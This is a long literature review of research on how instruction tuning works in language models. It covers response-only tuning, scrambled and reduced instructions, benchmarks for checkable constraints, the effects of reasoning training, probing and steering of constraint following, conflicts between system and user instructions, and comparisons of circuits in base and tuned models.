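Newer base models make the problem worse. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5 included instruction data in pretraining and that its base models can follow instructions. It describes Gemma 2 as keeping instruction data strictly separate from pretraining. The study measured how well steering vectors for analogies worked in several model families. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 3.05, almost the same as its tuned version's 3.14, while Gemma 2 base models scored roughly 1.4 to 1.9. If Gemma 2's pretraining did exclude instruction data, response tuning's success on Gemma 2 is more informative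 than the same result on Qwen would be.

Thomas (2025) reports a similar result from an informal test in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*. He gave the small Qwen3-0.6B-Base model a prompt laid out as a conversation between a user and a bot, and it gave a sensible answer to a question about the difference between reality and fiction. He concluded that a good enough base model can act as a chatbot without instruction tuning, noting that the model's documentation did not mention any. Given how the model's developers trained Qwen-2.5, this omission is weak evidence that pretraining contained no instruction data.

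### Different routes to the same behaviour

Response tuning shows that a model can learn to follow many instructions without training on pairs of instructions and responses. Ordinary instruction tuning, which uses these pairs, may still work differently. It could strengthen the connection between a request and its answer as well as make answers more likely in general. The fairly small difference in win rates does not rule this out, because AlpacaEval is not designed to separate these two effects.

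The rules show only that simple operations can be enough for instruction following. Hewitt and colleagues call them a constructive proof of this, and say that single-task training probably does not teach a model something like them. The rules would not make a model add hash marks to unrelated replies, as the math-tuned model does. They also leave every layer of the network unchanged, while the two training experiments updated all of the weights.

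Comparing response-tuned and instruction-tuned copies of the same base model would be a good way to find what pairing instructions with responses changes, because the copies can share everything except the instructions in the training data. A researcher could give both copies requests with a constraint that a program can check, then patch activations from the instruction-tuned copy into the response-tuned one. If the instruction-tuned copy met more constraints, and patching helped the response-tuned copy meet more of them too, the patched activations would show where in the model pairing had made a difference.

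## What tuning can teach instead of the instruction

Models can learn to follow instructions from responses alone, and when the training data also includes instructions, they may learn less from them than test scores suggest. Suppose a test involves classifying a film review as positive or negative, and a base model responds with a paragraph about the film. It scores zero, even if it can distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. If tuning teaches it to respond with one of the two words, it will be right about half the time even if it picks at random.

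### Definitions without the task

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) measured how much of the gain could come from this. They trained models on 756 English tasks and tested them on 119 others. Each prompt contained a task definition, one or two worked examples and the input. Their main model was a 770-million-parameter version of T5.

In one experiment, researchers reduced the definition of each classification task to its output space, the set of allowed answers. For example, one task presents a story with two possible middles and asks which makes the story incoherent. Its reduced definition was "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that call for free text, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models given the full definitions. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which got 4.4% of classification answers right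 before tuning, reached 59.2% with full definitions and 56.6% with reduced ones.

This suggests another explanation for why models tuned without instructions did worse on new tasks in the FLAN experiment. Kung and Peng agree that definitions help, but their evidence suggests that definitions help by listing the allowed answers.

A second experiment used worked examples that had the right format but the wrong answer. With up to 50 training instances per task, models trained on these examples did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. At 200 instances, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

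Kung and Peng then compared the tuned T5 with a program that picks an allowed answer at random, which got 42.6% of classification answers right. T5 got 12.8% right before tuning and 43% after training on a single instance per task, while the share of its replies that were allowed answers rose from 27% to 97%. Of its allowed answers, then, about 47% (12.8/27) were right before tuning and about 44% (43/97) after. On these numbers, the early gain came entirely from learning the answer format. With 200 instances per task the score reached 52%, so longer training did teach T5 something beyond format.

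Format can also change which model scores higher. T0 scored 34.0% on the same classification tasks, below random guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the allowed answers, it scored 51.3%, while the tuned T5 scored 47.1% under the same rule.

These results do not show that the models ignored their prompts. Prompts with a reduced definition still had two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task, and prompts with wrong examples still had the full definition. The models evidently used the examples, because wrong ones at test time lowered their scores, mainly on short analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?".

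Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned on more varied instructions, without training it on their tasks. Reducing the definitions lowered its score by 3.4 points on classification but by 9.6 on free text, where it had no list of answers to choose from.

The study is now mostly of historical interest. Kung and Peng point out that they tested no model above 7 billion parameters, no closed model and no reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also did not examine how well the models understood instructions before tuning.

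### Scrambled instructions

In a related test on newer models, Alajrami and colleagues damaged instructions in a tuning set of about 123,000 examples. They deleted small words such as "the"; shuffled, deleted or replaced a quarter of the words; inserted extra words; or added misspellings. They then tuned Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on versions of the set with different shares of damaged instructions.

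Even damaging every instruction did little harm. Llama 70B scored 78.6% on MMLU after training on damaged instructions and 78.1% after training on clean ones. In a separate experiment, the team shuffled all the words in every instruction used to tune Llama 8B. The model then solved 58% of school math problems, compared with 56% after normal tuning, a difference no larger than the variation in the measurements.

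Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noise discourages a model from relying on particular phrasings. A simpler possibility is that the models had plenty of other clues to the task. The noise affected only the instruction, so a training example could still contain a long paragraph followed by a shorter, simpler version of it. The test prompts also included three to eight worked examples. Even tuning on clean instructions often made little difference. For example, Qwen 7B scored 74.3% on MMLU both before and after it.

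Some of the figures for damaged test prompts also look unreliable. Untuned Qwen 7B solved 12.5% of the math problems when a quarter of the prompts were damaged and 42.7% when all of them were, though more damage should lower the score.

The errors may be more informative than the averages. Llama 70B, trained only on damaged instructions, could still answer questions about the correct order of adjectives when the question had misspellings or was missing small words. It failed when "correct" was changed to "following", which left "Which sentence has the following adjective order:" with no order after it, a question that a careful person could not answer either. Alajrami and colleagues give only a few such examples, but they suggest that the model relied on the key words despite being trained on scrambled instructions.

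### Copied style and borrowed facts

If tuning works without well-formed instructions, models may be learning much of their behavior from the responses. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) examined what models learn from responses in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They compared full tuning, which updates all the weights, with training a small LoRA adapter, using datasets that ranged from LIMA's thousand examples to a mix of 326,000.

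By Lin and colleagues' measure of shifted tokens, LoRA changed few word choices, mostly at the start of sentences, and training it on more data did not noticeably improve the replies. Full tuning changed word choices throughout the sentence. These wider changes did not necessarily reflect deeper learning, since GPT-4 rated a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples higher for accuracy and usefulness than a fully tuned one trained on 326,000.

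One problem was that models copied the style of their training responses. LIMA's responses are long and detailed, and a Llama-2 7B fully tuned on them wrote long, detailed replies whether or not it had the knowledge to fill them. Some replies began correctly and continued with invented facts. When Ghosh and colleagues instead trained the model on versions shortened by GPT-4, its replies had less depth but were more accurate and more helpful.

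The models also reused content from their training examples. When one fully tuned model was asked about the largest and shortest words in English, its answer included material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* reports that human experts examined 1,000 invented phrases from fully tuned models and traced 87% to training examples on similar concepts. For LoRA models, they traced 13.9% of 500 phrases.

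A fully tuned model may therefore learn to answer a question by imitating the answer to a similar training question, which works less well than responding to what the new question asks. The result also fits Ren and colleagues' finding that new facts in tuning data rarely help.

The tracing depends on the experts' judgement, though, because nobody retrained a model without the suspected examples. Part of the contrast between the two methods may also arise because the LoRA models learned less. Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, and LoRA usually needs a higher one. The study did not cover preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, and Meta's chat version of Llama-2 7B beat all the models the team tuned.

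### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

Guessing among two or three labels does little to help a model write exactly four bullet points. Constraints like this, which a program can check, therefore look like a better test of instruction following, but models can practise for them too. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, which tests how well the skill carries over to constraints that models have not practised. The benchmark has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

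GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench, while some models with only 2 billion parameters exceeded 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar constraints and how much from harder ones.

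Their training experiments give better evidence on this point. In one, they used reinforcement learning to train a model on IFEval's constraint types, but with different numbers from those in the test. For example, the training limits were 20 to 40 sentences and the test limits were 1 to 20. The model consistently did worse than one trained on the test's own range. If it had learned to read the number and count its sentences, the change of range should not have affected its performance. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

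In another experiment, they left whole categories of constraint out of training. Leaving out upper and lower case, or formatting, barely changed the IFEval score, while leaving out length or keywords lowered it the most. The small effect of the first two may not be evidence of transfer. The starting model already met 94% of the formatting constraints and 83% of the case constraints, but only 69% of the length constraints, so training had less room to improve formatting and case.

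Reinforcement learning on constraints did improve results on new types of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO and rewarded it for meeting IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of them from IFBench. The first two rows of the table give its scores before and after this training, with AlpacaEval as a measure of general reply quality.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
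|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| With rewards for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With an added reward for general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Memorising constraints does not easily explain the 19-point gain on IFBench. The gain still reflects fairly near transfer, because Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training constraints to cover skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying text from the prompt.

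The fall in AlpacaEval scores shows that the training made responses worse in other ways. One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, with several added constraints, including a minimum of 972 words and a list of keywords. The trained model printed the keywords over and over instead of solving the problem. The program checks only the constraints, so the reward did not discourage this.

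The run in the last row of the table added a reward model that scores whether the reply answers the request. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but kept only 4.5 of the 19 points gained on IFBench. The run lasted 1,100 steps, and longer training might have recovered more.

Reinforcement learning may be drawing on something the models could already do. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models met IFEval's constraints over 20% more often with 64 attempts than with one. Reinforcement learning can make the successful replies more likely. But some of these successes may be accidental. If a reply had a 5% chance of meeting a constraint by accident, at least one of 64 independent replies would meet it with probability $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. So the result shows that training has successes to reward, but it doesn't show that the models produced them by reading the constraint.

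### Training for long reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them to imitate other models' reasoning, use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or do both. If training teaches mainly what it rewards, a model given this training only on mathematics might become worse at keeping to a word limit.

The evidence of harm is clearest for supervised training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models' IFEval scores fell from 66.2% and 69.3% to 22.0% and 23.9% after supervised training on reasoning. Versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics scored 59.6% and 68.1%. Both supervised scores are below the 26.6% that Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from random weights, although the scoring may have differed. Scores this low could partly reflect replies that were cut off at the length limit or mixed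 reasoning into the answer.

*TUDUM* (2026) describes a milder case. Training Qwen3.5-27B to reason in Turkish lowered its IFEval score from 88.6% to 72.9%, and reinforcement learning on mathematics then raised it to at most 75.7%. The change of language may account for some of the loss.

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested math and instruction following together by adding constraints to 420 math prompts. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in 50.7% of prompts. The team also trained four base models. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 16.0% to 7.9% after supervised training and to 10.5% after reinforcement learning alone, while its math improved. The other three started at 10% or below and lost at most nine prompts each, too few to support much of a conclusion.

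Reasoning can also make models worse at following instructions, even without extra training. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to reason step by step before answering IFEval prompts, and 13 of 14 did worse. Llama-3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Reasoning helped with exact requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned its content but missed the word limit, or added a helpful explanation to a reply that should have contained only a quotation.

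Fu and colleagues think long reasoning puts too much text between the constraints and the answer. When they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, the share of prompts in which Qwen3-32B met all of them rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. They describe this as an inherent trade-off.

Other results cast doubt on a fixed trade-off. The weight-merging method in *RAIN-Merging* (2026) markedly improved a reasoning model's score on Fu and colleagues' constraints and left its performance in mathematics essentially unchanged. Pyatkin and colleagues got their best IFBench scores from base models that reasoned before answering and were rewarded for meeting constraints. Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7% this way, while its instruction-tuned version, trained with the ordinary chat template, reached 45.9%. Whether a model reasons seems to matter less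 than what its training rewards.

Models find it harder to follow instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on instructions about the language, format or length of their reasoning. Each complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell further on harder problems. A reward for the final answer does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning to 200 words.

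### Telling following from guessing

A pair of contradictory instructions can show whether a model is following instructions or guessing. For example, a researcher can give a model a film review and ask it to answer "yes" if the reviewer liked the film, then give it the same review and ask it to answer "no" if the reviewer liked the film. A model that ignores the instruction gives the same answer both times, so it is right exactly once. If each answer is scored separately, it gets 50%, the same as a model that guesses at random. If credit requires both answers to be right, the model that ignores the instruction gets 0%, the model that guesses gets 25%, and a model that follows the instructions and understands the review gets 100%.

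A model that fails such a test may still have processed the instruction, but a stronger learned pattern may have overridden it. Kung and Peng cite two studies from 2021 and 2022 in which language models did about as well with misleading prompts as with proper ones, but those models are long out of date.

Rewording an instruction tests for the opposite error. A model should give the same answer when the new wording keeps the meaning, and a different one when a changed key word alters it. Alajrami and colleagues' adjective questions include both kinds of change, but their main scores combine harmless misspellings with deletions that remove the point of the question.

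For constraints that a program can check, the simplest control is to run the same prompt without the constraint. If 30% of a model's replies contain no commas without the instruction and 90% contain none with it, the instruction accounts for only 60 of the 90 percentage points. Changing the number in a constraint is a stronger test, because a model that habitually writes short replies can satisfy "at most 20 sentences" by habit, but not both "exactly 7" and "exactly 12".

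These controls give mixed results for models from 2025. Random guessing cannot explain the gains on IFBench, so the models do use a constraint's wording to some extent. But the experiment with changed numbers shows that part of the skill depends on the values a model has practised. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026 on contradictory pairs, so those models' high scores on familiar tests don't show how much of the improvement comes from closer reading and how much from wider practice.

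## How the network keeps to a constraint while it writes

A model asked to write a résumé without the word "experience" has to avoid that word in every sentence. The network may register the request correctly and still use the word three sentences later. To connect the request to each choice of token, the network might use one general signal for whether a reply is meeting its instructions, or separate skills for avoiding words, counting sentences and writing JSON, a structured data format. If there is one signal, a probe trained on some constraints should also work on others.

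### A probe for success

In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (2025), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked for such a signal in four tuned models. They took five types of instruction from IFEval: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, leave placeholders in square brackets, and end with an exact phrase. They paired every type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about programmers, because each type in IFEval comes with its own tasks, and a probe could detect the task instead of the instruction.

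The models wrote replies, a program checked whether each one followed its instruction, and the researchers trained linear probes to predict the result from the residual stream. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random successful reply above a random failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks. On a type of instruction left out of training, they scored between 0.50 and 0.56, and training on 23 types instead of five did not help.

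Heo and colleagues conclude that models may "know" in advance whether they will comply, but that no single direction covers all instructions. A simpler explanation for both results is that a probe could do well by detecting only the type of instruction, since Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded 86% of the time at using a word often enough and only 19% of the time at avoiding keywords. The score of such a probe can be calculated from the published success rates.

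| Model | Probe on new tasks | Type of instruction alone | Probe on new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The third column assumes that one probe covered all five types, as the description of the experiment suggests. If so, the type alone would have predicted success slightly better than the probe did. A probe that had learned to recognise types would also have no basis for predicting success on a new type. The failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence against a general signal, because training would have favoured the type as the easier cue even if a general signal existed. A better test would train and score the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures within each type.

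Adding the probe's direction to the last layer's activations had a small effect. Success rates rose from 57% to 59% for the smaller Llama model and by three to six percentage points for the other three models, while random directions lowered them. The researchers fitted the direction on the same prompts they tested it on, though they report that a version fitted on separate prompts did only slightly worse. Subtracting the direction lowered success to 54% for Mistral and 60% for Phi-3, not much below the 56% and 63% that random directions gave.

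To find out what the direction represents, Heo and colleagues changed 20 prompts that banned certain keywords. They reworded each prompt, made its instruction easier, or replaced the task with a more familiar one. Of the three changes, rewording moved the activations most closely along the direction in both Llama models. The researchers suggest that this is why rewording can fix a failed prompt. This is plausible, but they compared only the activations and did not report whether the rewordings that moved them the right way led to more successful replies.

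### Steering towards one constraint

Even without a general direction, each constraint could have its own. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) computed a separate steering vector for each instruction. They took pairs of prompts, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without "Format the output as JSON", and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. The steering vector *u* is this average, scaled to length one.

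While the model processes a new prompt and writes its reply, a program adds $c\,u$ to the activation at one layer and every token position. For format instructions, $c = \bar z - h \cdot u$, where $h$ is the current activation and $\bar z$ is the average of $h \cdot u$ at the last token of prompts that contain the instruction. If the average for prompts that ask for JSON is 12 and the current activation's value along the direction $u$ is 4, the program adds $8u$. Because it repeats this at each token, the push does not fade as the reply gets longer.

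The team tested four tuned models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Without the constraint in the prompt, replies met it about 10% of the time, sometimes by accident. Adding the vector raised this to about 30%. With the constraint in the prompt but without the vector, the models complied between 60% and 90% of the time, so the vector evidently reproduces only part of the written instruction's effect. Using both together produced a statistically significant gain over the written instruction alone only for Phi-3.

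The vector did not work well for instructions to end with a particular sentence. That sentence differs from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes it. When the researchers decoded the vectors into words, the one for JSON promoted "{" and "json", but the one for Urdu promoted "Islam" and "Pakistan". The Urdu vector seems to contain associations with the language as well as, or perhaps instead of, a command to write in it.

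Vectors computed from prompts that banned a word made the model more likely to use it. The word was apparently active in the network at the end of the prompt, while the ban must work in some way that the average difference misses. Stolfo and colleagues reduced the word's use by computing a vector for including it and subtracting that vector, but this is probably not how the model itself follows a ban.

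To control length, the researchers computed one vector from requests to be brief. Asked for a film plot, Phi-3 wrote 324 words without steering, 81 at a steering strength of 20 and 23 at 40. At 20, the vector also helped the model stay within limits of one to five sentences. Since the vector and its strength were the same for every limit, the vector presumably made the model write less rather than count better. The researchers also report positive results for exact lengths, which are a fairer test of counting.

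Vectors from the tuned Gemma 2 models also worked on the base versions. For the 2-billion-parameter model, they raised compliance more than vectors computed from the base model itself. The base model must therefore already have layers that can turn such a vector into the requested format, even if it produces a less useful one from the written request.

*SAIF* (He and colleagues, 2025) finds its steering directions with sparse autoencoders. Like the steering experiments above, it shows that a constraint can have a direction that affects the reply, but neither method shows that different constraints share a mechanism. In the experiments above, vectors for two constraints worked together when the researchers applied them at different layers, as one might expect if the constraints were at least partly separate.

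### One general probe and nine specialists

Rocchetti and Ferrara tested the idea of a shared mechanism more directly. They used nine tasks: writing an exact number of characters, writing an exact number of words, producing JSON, including a given word, leaving out a given word, and writing with a given topic, sentiment, toxicity or level of formality. For each of three tuned models, they trained a specialist probe on each task and a general probe on all nine. Each probe classified whether a response met the prompt's constraint.

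Averaged over layers and positions, the general probe was right 72% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, 68% for Gemma 2 2B and 63% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The specialist probes ranged from 60% to 84%, averaging about 76%, 75% and 71% for the same three models, so the general probe was four to eight points behind the average specialist. *How LLMs Follow Instructions* describes the general probe as consistently worse, but it beat the topic specialist in all three models. A probe that handles nine tasks would probably do somewhat worse even if the tasks had a lot in common.

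The specialist probes' results on each other's tasks are better evidence of separate skills. Most did poorly on tasks other than their own, with exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which reached 78% to 87% on the sentiment and word-exclusion tasks.

The pair also removed the information one probe relied on and measured the effect on another. To do this, they fitted a linear classifier for one task, deleted its direction from the activations, fitted another to what remained, and continued until accuracy fell below 55%. They then tested a second task's probe on the reduced activations and computed

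$$\text{normalised drop} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}} - 0.5},$$

where *A* is accuracy. A fall from 90% to 70% gives 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which means that the probe lost half of its advantage over guessing. Most pairs of tasks showed little dependence, and some dependence ran in only one direction. Removing the general probe's information hardly affected most specialists.

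These results favour separate skills, though the experiment tested only whether the probes depend on the deleted information. Rocchetti and Ferrara call the removal causal, but to show that the model itself uses this information, they would have had to let it write with those directions removed and check whether it broke more constraints.

### Whether the signal comes before the writing

In the same study, probes did no better than guessing at the end of the prompt. Their accuracy rose sharply once the response began, stayed between 85% and 95%, and peaked at the end-of-sequence token. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model plans little beforehand, monitors the constraint as it writes, and may check it at the end. Heo and colleagues had found almost the reverse. Their probes scored high before and after the reply but only 0.54 to 0.58 halfway through.

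An appendix to *How LLMs Follow Instructions* explains much of the conflict. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected a fixed set of texts from four language models and from sources such as news articles and product reviews, then ran each prompt and text through the network in a single pass, so the models under study did not write the responses during the experiment. To create failures, they paired a prompt with a text that was correct for a different version of the same task, such as a twenty-word sentence after a request for five words.

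The prompt for five words therefore appears with a suitable sentence in one example and an unsuitable one in another. Activations in these models depend only on the current token and those before it, so at the end of the prompt they are identical in both examples, and no probe could use them to predict which sentence the researchers had placed next. Accuracy there must be about 50% even if the model plans every reply of its own in detail, so the result is not evidence against planning. The peak at the end could also occur without a final check, since by then the network has read the whole text and the probe has the most information to use.

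It is also unclear whether the probes detect compliance. Swapping texts between prompts is a sensible precaution, because the same positive review can follow one prompt and violate another, so its sentiment alone doesn't show whether it complies. But swapping cannot easily produce failures when the instruction is to leave out a word. A sentence written to avoid "dog" will usually avoid "recipe" too, so most of the failures had to come from a different kind of text, and a probe might detect that difference instead of the failure. The probes for character count exceeded 90% accuracy within the first layers, which is surprisingly early for a network to have compared the length of a text with a number in the prompt.

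As a check, the researchers measured how strongly ordinary text, with no instruction, activated the directions that the probes used. In Qwen, ordinary text often activated them more strongly than text written under a constraint did, so those directions seem to reflect general features of language. The results were better for Llama, where activation was weak for all tasks except topic and toxicity. However, the ordinary text also lacked the chat template, which might account for some of the difference.

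Even a probe that compares the text with the request might be detecting only how unlikely the text is. A network trained to predict text will assign a low probability to an angry review after a request for a positive one, whether or not it has a mechanism for keeping its own replies positive.

Testing for planning requires the model to write its own replies. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind on four base models and their tuned versions. Probes on the prompt alone predicted the length of the reply, the number of reasoning steps, which animal a story would feature and whether an answer would be correct, all better than chance. Length and number of steps were easier to predict for the tuned models. The probes also kept some of their accuracy on a second dataset for the same kind of task.

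This makes it hard to defend a general claim that models do not plan. But Dong and colleagues did not test whether a model plans how to meet a constraint. Some of the predictions may also be based on the kind of request, since a prompt for an essay leads to a longer reply than a question about a capital city.

### Who gave the instruction

A prompt sometimes contains two instructions that no reply can satisfy at once. A developer's system message, which comes before the conversation, may require JSON while the user asks for plain English. Developers usually want the network to follow the system message. If the network keeps track of who gave an instruction, attributing the same words to a different sender should change which instruction it follows.

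Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested this with 1,080 scenarios and 14 open models, running most of the models both with and without reasoning. In one scenario, five sources each ask for a different way of capitalising the names of data fields. The wording stays fixed while the experiment changes where each instruction appears, which role sends it and what label it has.

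Position strongly affected which instruction models followed. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the lines were in separate messages, that share was 23% to 63%. When an operator's instruction came first in the system message and conflicted with a later line, all the Qwen models usually followed the later line. OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the operator's instruction when they acted. When the task was to choose a tool or a place to write a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often when it was in the system message than when the same text came first in a user message with a label naming the operator.

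In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found equally large differences between models. Each of their eight models met the constraints at least 94% of the time when the instructions did not conflict. When they did conflict, compliance with the system message ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. The researchers also tested each model with both instructions in one user message. Compared with that baseline, moving the system instruction to the system role made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often and Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less often.

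They call models like Llama "anti-hierarchy", but their comparison both moves an instruction into the system role and puts the two instructions in separate messages. Laddha and colleagues, who did not test Llama, found that separation alone lowered the first line's score by 20 to 61 points in their models. The same effect could make a model seem to give the system message low priority because of its role, when it is only giving priority to the later message.

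In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) used probes on the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B to predict the outcome of a conflict between instructions before the reply began, with an AUC above 0.89. The study also covered conflicts within a single user message, where one instruction came from a chief executive and the other from an intern, or where a majority backed one of them. The probe directions for these conflicts were similar to one another but distinct from the direction for conflicts between system and user instructions. This is evidence against a single signal for authority, but the model may still represent the system role in some other way.

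Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted the outcome in the same model from its activations with 97% accuracy. Unlike the earlier probing study of single constraints, they also trained a classifier on descriptions of the prompt: which constraints were in conflict, how each side had phrased its demand and which side wanted which option. This classifier reached 80%, so the activations seem to contain additional information. But it adds up a separate weight for each description, so it cannot represent effects that depend on two descriptions in combination, such as a model's preference for English over Spanish whichever side asks for it. A better classifier might close some of the gap.

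The probes again failed to generalise across categories of constraint. Those trained on one category averaged 50% on the others in Qwen2.5-7B, which is no better than guessing, and 56% in gpt-oss-20b. The internal pattern that indicates how a conflict is resolved appears to differ between, say, tone and format.

Steering can test whether any of these directions favours a sender. Zeng took the average difference between conflicts over majority opinion and conflicts over the system role, and used it as a steering vector on prompts where one instruction asked for under 5 words and the other for more than 30. Replies got shorter whether the system or the user asked for the short one. *Who is In Charge?* interprets this as stronger instruction following regardless of role. A simpler interpretation is that the vector shortens replies. The example involved only one question, about the capital of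 China.

The other team had more success by averaging the probe directions from four conflicts and adding the result to Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12. Among coherent replies, compliance with the system message rose from 13% to 53%. Adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance only to 16%, so a direction that predicts the outcome well may still be a poor way to control it. A few replies were wrongly counted as compliant, including one that avoided the past tense by using the future, which the program counted as present tense.

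It is uncertain whether the averaged direction means "follow the system". For bullet points against numbered lists, and for two opening greetings, it increased compliance with the system instruction whichever option the instruction specified. For JSON against plain English, compliance reached 85% when the system instruction specified plain English but stayed near zero when it specified JSON. A direction that tracked who sent the instruction should have helped in both cases, whereas one that simply discouraged JSON would produce this pattern.

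## What differs inside base and tuned models

Tuning changes a network's weights but not its architecture, so a tuned model has the same layers and attention heads as its base model. Researchers can therefore run both on the same text and compare them head by head.

Tuning could change the inside of a base model in two ways. It could reweight what was already there, so that the same attention heads do the same jobs but affect the output more or less strongly. Or it could build new structure, so that some part of the tuned model does a job that nothing in the base model did. The line between the two is blurry, because a large enough change to a head's weights gives it a new job. The distinction still matters, because if tuning mostly reweights, most of what researchers learn about a base model should also hold for the assistants built from it.

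### Early evidence for reuse

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned models by using gradients to estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the output, and by interpreting patterns in attention heads and feed-forward layers. The paper reported three differences. The tuned models recognised which part of a prompt was the instruction and kept drawing on it throughout the response. Their attention heads captured more word relationships involving instruction verbs. Their feed-forward layers had "rotated" pretrained knowledge towards the tasks users ask for, which suggests that tuning redirected this knowledge more than it replaced it.

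The first finding is closest to instruction following, but it relies on gradients. A gradient only estimates the effect of a very small change to the input, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that alters the network and measures the result.

Other researchers studied how fine-tuning changes a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, or keeping track of facts such as which object is in which box, and found that fine-tuning enhanced the existing circuit without replacing it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites Jain and colleagues (2024) for similar evidence that fine-tuning reweights a model's components. For arithmetic, however, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the important components stayed the same but the connections between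 them shifted.

Base and tuned models should give the same answers to arithmetic and entity-tracking problems, so there was little reason for tuning to replace the circuits that solve them. A task where tuning changes the answer would be a harder test of whether tuning preserves the base model's circuits.

### A false statement in the prompt

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) used such a task. One of its prompts reads "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model can follow the prompt and write "basketball", or follow what it learned in pretraining and write "football". The researchers tested base and tuned versions of three small models on 764 to 870 prompts like this, and also on longer passages that presented the same false claim with supporting detail. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model followed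 the false claim.

| Model | Short claim, base | Short claim, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The tuned models followed the short claim far less often than the base models. With the longer passages, most of the difference disappeared. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models sceptical of unsupported claims but not of well-presented ones. However, the passages also repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with a question and the word "Answer". They may have worked partly because they looked like a familiar task, answering a question from a text.

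To find the heads responsible, the researchers estimated how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model between the two answers. They then listed the highest-scoring heads in each base model and in its tuned version, and measured the overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share eight heads, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The overlap between two random lists would rarely exceed about 0.05.

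The average overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. Pandere and colleagues had decided in advance to treat values above 0.6 as evidence of reweighting and values below 0.3 as evidence of rewiring, so Qwen is at the threshold for reweighting. Qwen's lower overlap is slightly odd, since Qwen-2.5 base models were already trained on instruction data and might be expected to resemble their tuned versions most. The important heads also stayed in the upper half of the network, and only two or three per family switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory.

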